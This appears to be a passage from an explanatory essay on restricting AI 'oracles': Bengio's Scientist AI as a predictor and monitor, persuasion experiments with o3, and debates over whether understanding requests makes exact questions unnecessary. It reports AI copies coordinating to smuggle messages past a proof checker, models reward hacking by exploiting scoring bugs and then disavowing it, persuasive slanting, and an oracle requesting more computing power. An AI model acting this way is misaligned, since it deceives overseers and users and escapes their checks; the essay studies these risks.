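The scheme uses a new copy of the system for each question and destroys any copy that fails to supply a proof. Christiano assumed that every copy would therefore answer honestly. Yudkowsky replied that the copies could coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do. If the early copies pretended to find nothing, people would keep asking about longer proofs, and the copies could eventually supply one containing the message they wanted. After further objections, Christiano added a note saying that the scheme doesn't work at all.

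Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* gives a narrower version in an imaginary conversation. People choose a theorem in advance, the AI writes a proof in a standard system of mathematical axioms, and a checker reports one bit, whether the proof is valid, before everything else is destroyed. The sceptic agrees that this might be safe but objects that it is nearly useless for reducing the larger danger from AI, because researchers working on that danger seldom know which theorem they need. If the AI could also suggest theorems, it could again send people much more information.

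### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has revived several of these ideas. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing what he calls Scientist AI, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Its central component is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. A probability has no tone, and when rounded to the nearest percent it has only 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits of information.

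In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training the predictor on text rewritten to separate facts from claims. For example, a brochure's statement that new bridges save money would become a record that a builder said so in a particular year. The predictor would then have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, instead of learning to talk like a builder. They would also make training "consequence-invariant", which means that nothing that happens because people read a prediction may affect how the algorithm adjusts the predictor. This rules out reader ratings and rewards for forecasts that come true.

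*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) draws on the older designs and cites Armstrong and O'Rourke for one idea, asking what would happen if the system gave a particular answer. For the company at risk of bankruptcy, users would ask how likely bankruptcy would be if the system announced 10%, and how likely if it announced 95%. The answers are 10% and 95%, so either announcement would be accurate. In Bengio and colleagues' design, separate code that people can inspect chooses between the two announcements, using published criteria such as avoiding harm.

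Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this system could therefore give useful forecasts about a world where people read them. But it has to learn during training to answer such "what if" questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They group possible predictors by how well they fit the training data. If *r* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *c* is the most that training could multiply that share, then the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *c* × *r*. As an illustration, if *r* were one in a billion and *c* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *r* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors,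 and that *c* is small because training never rewards such errors for their effects.

This argument works better against a coordinated plot than against a slight bias. A predictor can overrate new bridges by a few points without any coordination, because of gaps in its data. Bengio and colleagues exclude both honest mistakes and deliberate misuse from their guarantee. Their paper sets out requirements for the program that would separate facts from claims, but it doesn't supply the program.

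Persuasive wording could re-enter through the system's explanations. Besides the predictor, the design has a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to an untrusted prover whose work a trusted verifier checks, much as in Aaronson's proposal. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading arguments, as long as the predictor evaluates them neutrally. Neutral evaluation protects the final probability better than it protects someone who reads the arguments. If the generator showed the council only three of ten reports, all unfavourable, the predictor could confirm that all three were genuine and still put the chance of failure at 50%. A councillor who paid more attention to the reports than to the probability could come away far more alarmed than 50% warrants.

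Scientist AI may be most useful where nobody reads its prose. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*, a September 2026 paper, describes using the predictor to supervise other systems. If an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the risk, and a program can then make the one-bit decision to allow or block the installation without a human reader.

### Why companies chose the wide channel

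Most of what people want from a chatbot doesn't fit on a list of permitted answers. A letter, a lesson or a piece of advice needs many words, and usually no machine can score it against a later outcome. Hiding one answer in 100 would also annoy the customers who asked for it.

Short answers also have a safety drawback. A councillor who reads only "replace" can't be swayed by slanted adjectives, but she also can't examine the reasons or ask what happened to the other seven reports. She has to trust the recommendation or ignore it. A longer answer gives the system more leeway over wording, but it also gives her more to check.

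Competition also pushes developers towards less limited systems. *Relevant limited AI*, an essay on restricted oracles, argues that humanity isn't coordinated enough to keep building only one kind of AI indefinitely, so a safe but limited design doesn't stop others from building something more useful. Bengio himself has moved some way towards systems that act. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the mathematics behind his honest predictor could also be used to build an agent, with similar guarantees.

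Pre-training resembles the counterfactual oracle, since a model's predictions can't change the text it is predicting. Everitt and colleagues note that a system trained on answers it can't affect still acts, after release, as if its answers had no effect on what it predicts. The model still learns persuasive writing from the people it imitates, but pre-training doesn't reward it for persuading anyone.

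Then companies train the model on ratings from people who have read its answers, whereas the counterfactual oracle can earn reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. Training on mathematics and computer code is closer to Aaronson's remedy, because a program can often check the result. But the program checks only the proof or the code, so training on ratings can still make the model's explanation to the user persuasive.

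## Whether an AI that understands vague requests still needs exact questions

Developers can limit what an oracle may answer, and users can limit it too by choosing what to ask. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised people to ask an oracle narrow, specific questions. They also held that an oracle has to grasp difficult human concepts before it can give useful answers. These two claims seem to conflict, because it is hard to see why anyone should word a question carefully if the system already grasps what people mean.

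Set out in full, the objection to exact questions runs like this:

1. A system that manipulates readers must have a good model of them.
2. A system with a good model of people can tell what they mean by a vague question.
3. A system that can tell what people mean will answer the question they meant.
4. So people who worry about manipulation have no need to word their questions exactly.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that exact wording does nothing except tell the system what the person wants.

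### The two jobs of an exact question

Suppose an engineer asks an oracle, "How do I make a perfect battery?" She could judge a battery by how much energy it stores for its weight, how many charges it survives or how little it costs, and the word "perfect" doesn't choose between these. Imagine three designs with the following scores out of ten:

| Design | Energy for its weight | Lifespan | Cheapness |
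|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 9 |

If energy counts for half of the total and the other two qualities for a quarter each, A wins with 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 6.5, beating C (6.0) and B (5.5). If lifespan counts for half instead, B wins with 6.75, and if cheapness does, C wins with 7.0. The oracle could therefore recommend any of the three and defend its choice.

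If the oracle knows that the engineer designs storage for solar panels in remote villages, it can infer that she wants B, because weight hardly matters there and replacing batteries would be a nuisance. Understanding may even serve her better than exact wording would, since she might forget to mention that the battery shouldn't catch fire, and a system that understands people wouldn't need to be told. Exact wording is needed here only to convey what she wants, so a system that understands her can largely do without it.

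An exact question also reduces the oracle's leeway. After the oracle has worked out that the engineer wants B, it can still choose which of B's drawbacks to mention, which supplier to name as an example, and whether to open with a warehouse fire or with a village whose lights stayed on. All of these answers give her what she meant. She would presumably also prefer not to be steered, and a system that cared about her wishes would respect that, but she can't check whether it did. Understanding her better doesn't reduce this leeway and, if anything, gives the system a better idea of which version would persuade her.

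An exact version of the request would be "Which of these three cells will keep the largest share of its capacity after 1,000 charges at 25°C? Reply A, B or C." Only one letter is right, and a laboratory can find out which by charging the cells. To promote a different cell, an oracle would have to give a wrong answer, which the test could expose.

The exact version has drawbacks. Somebody had to choose the three cells and decide to judge them by lifespan. The oracle can answer only with a letter, so it can't mention a fourth design that beats all three or warn that B leaks in hot weather. In that respect the exact question conveys less of what the engineer wants than the vague one did, since she wants power for villages. Careful wording can also convey a great deal without reducing leeway much. A forty-page specification may state every requirement for the battery and still permit countless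 blueprints.

A sensible engineer would therefore ask an open question to learn what designs exist, and then exact questions about the claims her decision depends on. An exact question would also have helped the councillor who read an answer quoting three unfavourable reports on her bridge. "How many of the ten engineers' reports are unfavourable?" has one right answer, five, which would have corrected the slant. But she would have needed to know that there were ten reports before she could ask.

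### Persuading people without finding out what they think

The objection starts from the claim that a manipulator needs a good model of its readers. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to understand people in terms of what they believe and want.

In the game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as public trust in AI, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the listener knows only five. Learning the right two of the missing four makes the persuader's proposal the listener's best choice, but learning all four makes a different proposal best. A persuader who wants to win by choosing which facts to reveal therefore has to know what the listener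 already knows and cares about. In some games the persuader can see this on the screen, and in others the persuader has to ask.

The researchers first used a simple program as the listener. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information, and changed its choice only when new facts served the values they had assigned it. In their third experiment, the listeners were people who chose according to their own values. The persuaders were either people or OpenAI's o3.

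| Listener | Persuader | Success when the persuader had to find out the listener's views | Success when the persuader could see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People | People | 37% | 54% |

o3 did no better against the program than a persuader who revealed facts at random, unless it could see the program's information and preferences. Human persuaders asked more questions and revealed fewer facts. But o3 did much better against people, even though it didn't ask more questions. When it had to find out someone's views, it asked about them only 0.6 times per game on average and stated about five facts.

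Moore and colleagues also worked out how often the facts o3 gave people would have convinced a listener who responded only to those facts. Across both versions of the third experiment, the facts would have been enough in 12% of games, yet o3 persuaded people in 66%. It must often have succeeded by other means, perhaps through the sheer amount of information or by changing what people cared about. In one conversation, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

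These percentages come from very few games (43% is 10 out of 23, and 94% is 17 out of 18). When o3 had to find out people's views, its small lead over human persuaders could easily be chance. The researchers' exclusion rules had removed more than half of the games, and when they relaxed those rules, the gap between o3's own two results with people was no longer statistically significant. o3's lead over human persuaders when both could see the listener's views held up under either set of rules. The model dates from April 2025. Its failure with the program may reflect weak planning or memory, or the program's unnatural silence, instead of a failure to understand minds.

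Still, a system can evidently persuade people even if it does little to find out what they think. This fits the large British experiments on political persuasion, in which information about the listener added less than half a point to the persuasive effect. A system trained to praise every question can do so without any model of the reader.

A weaker form of the claim still holds. o3 had learned from human writing which arguments tend to work, which is a kind of model of people in general. General knowledge is also enough to see that a perfect battery shouldn't explode. But a vague question usually leaves out something about the particular person asking, such as which villages the engineer has in mind, and o3 often persuaded people without learning such details about them. A system could therefore be persuasive enough to worry about and still misread a vague question.

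People often make a question more specific by describing themselves, and the 94% result suggests this has a drawback. If an engineer adds that she lost a warehouse to a fire and couldn't face another, she reveals that the oracle could sway her by opening with a story about a fire. It's uncertain how much this would help the oracle, because the game was designed to make the listener's values decisive. But she loses nothing by being exact about the battery and saying little about her fears.

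### From knowing what someone wants to doing it

A system may understand a request perfectly and still not do what the person wanted, but older thought experiments seldom separated this problem from misunderstanding. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, and concludes that "No wish is safe." The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be far from its centre, and the device can satisfy the request by hurling her out. He specified an exact outcome but did not include her survival. He also has a button to press if he regrets a result, but the device avoids any future in which he presses it, so a burning beam crushes him as he reaches for the button.

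The story is a warning against giving an exact goal to something powerful that shares none of the user's other concerns. It isn't a reason to avoid exact questions that allow only a one-letter reply, because the oracle has almost no freedom in how it answers them.

Language models seemed to make such stories out of date. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, observed that GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said, and that it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He wrote that instructions can fail because they don't capture what the person wants, or because the recipient doesn't want to obey. Barnett claimed that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had expected both problems to be hard. As evidence, he cited a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares discussed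 the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magical broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional portrayal of AI. Barnett replied that he didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

Current models mostly follow the intended meaning of a request, even when it has misspellings, missing context or badly chosen words. If someone asks a chatbot how to get a parent out of a burning building, it will not suggest using explosives. Ordinary users no longer need to spend time perfecting a question to avoid a disastrously literal answer.

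Barnett's critics answered that understanding was never the hard part. Their slogan was "the genie knows but doesn't care", a phrase from Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI. Bensinger argues, in a passage Barnett quotes, that programmers give a system its aims before it understands what they want, and while their own understanding of human values is imperfect. If they get the aims slightly wrong, the system won't correct them even after it learns what the programmers wanted, because it will judge any correction by the aims it already has. MIRI's 2017 research agenda compares this to people who know that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

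One commenter on Barnett's essay replied that language models reverse this order. They learn human concepts from text before anyone trains them to behave in particular ways, so developers can refer to concepts the model already has. A developer who wants honest answers doesn't need to define honesty in code. This is a good reply to the argument about timing, but understanding honesty doesn't ensure that a model will be honest, since raters can still reward an answer that only seems honest.

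Yudkowsky commented that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. That ability is limited reassurance, since a flatterer needs it as much as a faithful adviser does. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences. He doubted that much more powerful systems would do so robustly, by which he meant in unfamiliar situations, under far greater pressure to succeed, and without also caring about other things. He would be more hopeful if nobody could talk models into breaking their rules, even without extra filters on inputs and outputs.

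Critics also disputed how much a model's good judgement matters. One pointed out that a program could phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves the problem of making a powerful AI behave well. Defenders of Barnett replied that the person would be slow, would lack context and might be less intelligent than the system asking. These objections don't apply to a language model's grasp of values, because it is part of the same system that makes the decision.

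A person can see whether a chatbot answered the question she meant, but not whether it used its leeway honestly in choosing the supplier or the opening story. Years of well-understood questions therefore show that a system follows people's intentions where they can check, but show much less about what it does where they can't. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

An oracle that answers what it thinks the user meant also has more discretion than one that answers the literal question. If the engineer asks "A, B or C?", it might write three paragraphs about a fourth battery because it thinks she would want to know. It would often be right, but she can't check the answer against the oracle's idea of what she really wanted, as she can against the words of her question.

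Bostrom suggested that a genie could describe what it was going to do before doing it, so that its owner could object. In *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace notes that the consequences of a large plan are too complicated for anyone to read in full, so the genie has to summarise them. This gives the genie a great deal of leeway in what it writes, and its owner will notice a troubling detail only if the genie points it out.

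### Models that know what people meant and do something else

In tests, AI models have already understood what users wanted and done something else. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers cheated on tasks it had set. Instead of solving the problem, the models exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the set-up to get impossibly high scores, which is known as reward hacking. They showed awareness that users didn't intend this behaviour, and they disavowed cheating when asked about it.

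Spelling out the intention may not help either. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports results for several versions of a task's instructions. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions and 95% with an added request to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The request clearly didn't reduce reward hacking, though the difference doesn't prove that it caused an increase.

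These results also show that an exact target isn't enough. An automatic score is about as exact as a target can be, and the models reached it without doing the work. An exact question likewise constrains an oracle only if the oracle can't interfere with the check. The engineer's one-letter question protects her because a laboratory tests the answer by charging the cells. It would protect her much less if the oracle also wrote the software that recorded the measurements.

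An optimist can fairly reply that a question typed into a chatbot has no scoring code for the model to attack, and that cheating on a test is different from slanting an answer about batteries. But chatbots' answers are scored during training, and this can leave habits unrelated to understanding the question. MIRI recounts a case, described by OpenAI in April 2026, in which a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to comparable answers without them. Models learned to mention such creatures, and OpenAI then used their output to train further models, which strengthened the habit.

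A battery recipe that compares a faulty cell to a goblin can still be correct and answer the question the engineer meant. The goblin is easy to notice, but a habit of mentioning one battery chemistry slightly more warmly than another could arise in the same way and would be much harder to spot. Understanding the engineer's question better would not remove this habit. If the question allowed only a one-letter reply, the habit could affect the reply only by changing the letter.

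### Letting the system ask what was meant

An AI could spare people the work of writing an exact question by asking them what they mean, provided that it recognises the request as ambiguous. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article on AIs that carry out limited tasks, lists the ability to consult the user before and during a task as an advantage of such systems. If an engineer asked for a perfect battery, the AI might reply, "Do you care most about weight, lifespan or price?" The engineer would then have a precise question without having known in advance which distinctions mattered.

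But a clarifying question is also part of the system's output, and it can steer her. "Do you want to avoid the risk of fire?" makes her think about fires. Asking her to choose between weight, lifespan and price leaves out toxic waste. If the oracle helps write the question it then answers, some of its leeway just moves to an earlier stage of the conversation. It could also ask for resources instead of facts, explaining that it could design a much better battery with more computing power or access to the laboratory's equipment. She might find each request reasonable. She would be safer drawing up the question with a colleague, or with a second system that has no part in answering it.

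Current chatbots rarely ask for clarification where a person would, according to research cited in *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026). Given an incomplete question, they tend to fill in the missing details and commit to an answer. The reply is confident and specific, and it may not show how many details the model supplied.

### Vague personal questions

Cheng and colleagues are interested in what people ask chatbots about their own lives. They use "oracle" to describe treating a chatbot as an authority that judges and decides personal matters with no agreed right answer. Typical questions are whether to leave a partner or quit a job.

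The argument from understanding is weakest when someone hasn't decided what she wants. Whether she should quit her job depends on how much she values security, money and free time. If she hasn't settled that, the system can't work it out, however well it understands people. It has to choose the weights itself, as it did for the perfect battery, but it has no facts like those about villages or solar panels to show which weights are hers, so its answer may help create the preference it appears to report.

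Cheng and colleagues pair questions that ask for a verdict with alternatives that leave the verdict to the person:

| Asks for a verdict | Leaves the verdict to the person |
|---|---|
| "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
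| "What should my fitness goals be?" | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |

A narrow question protects people only when something outside the conversation can show that the answer was wrong. A laboratory can test a battery, for example. Asking whether a text message means that a friend is upset is also narrow in one sense, since "yes" or "no" would answer it, but a bare "yes" may change how the reader treats the friend before anything has confirmed it. Asking for several interpretations gives the system far more leeway over which ones to list and which to put first, but the reader then at least has to judge for herself. She could also ask something narrow that she can check, such as which words in the message might sound annoyed, or she could ask the friend.

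To find out how often people ask for verdicts, the researchers recruited 52 Americans to run their chat histories through an AI classifier, which labelled 140,834 messages sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The odds that a person's question on a personal matter asked for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. At that rate, someone who asked for verdicts in 50% of these questions one year would do so in about 58% the next. However, requests for verdicts did not detectably rise as a share of all messages, either in this sample or in a larger public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. All 52 volunteers also already used chatbots for personal matters, so the results are weak evidence about people in general.

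Only 12 of the 52 volunteers correctly named the kind of personal request they made most often. When a type of verdict was among someone's three most common requests, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time. After seeing the results, 19 people said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts, though nobody checked whether they did. One said, "Right now I just type what comes to my head," and resolved to think about questions before asking them.

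A chatbot's behavior also slightly affects how people phrase their questions. The researchers applied their classifier to a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them or one that did neither. People asked for a verdict in 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% of messages to the contradicting one, compared with 4.4% of messages to the balanced one.

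Of the 52 volunteers, only six leaned towards a chatbot that mainly told them what to do, while 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance. When Cheng and colleagues instructed models to reason about users' long-term goals before answering, the models still didn't give fewer verdicts. A chatbot may be able to work out that someone torn between two jobs wants help thinking it through, and still tell her which one to take.
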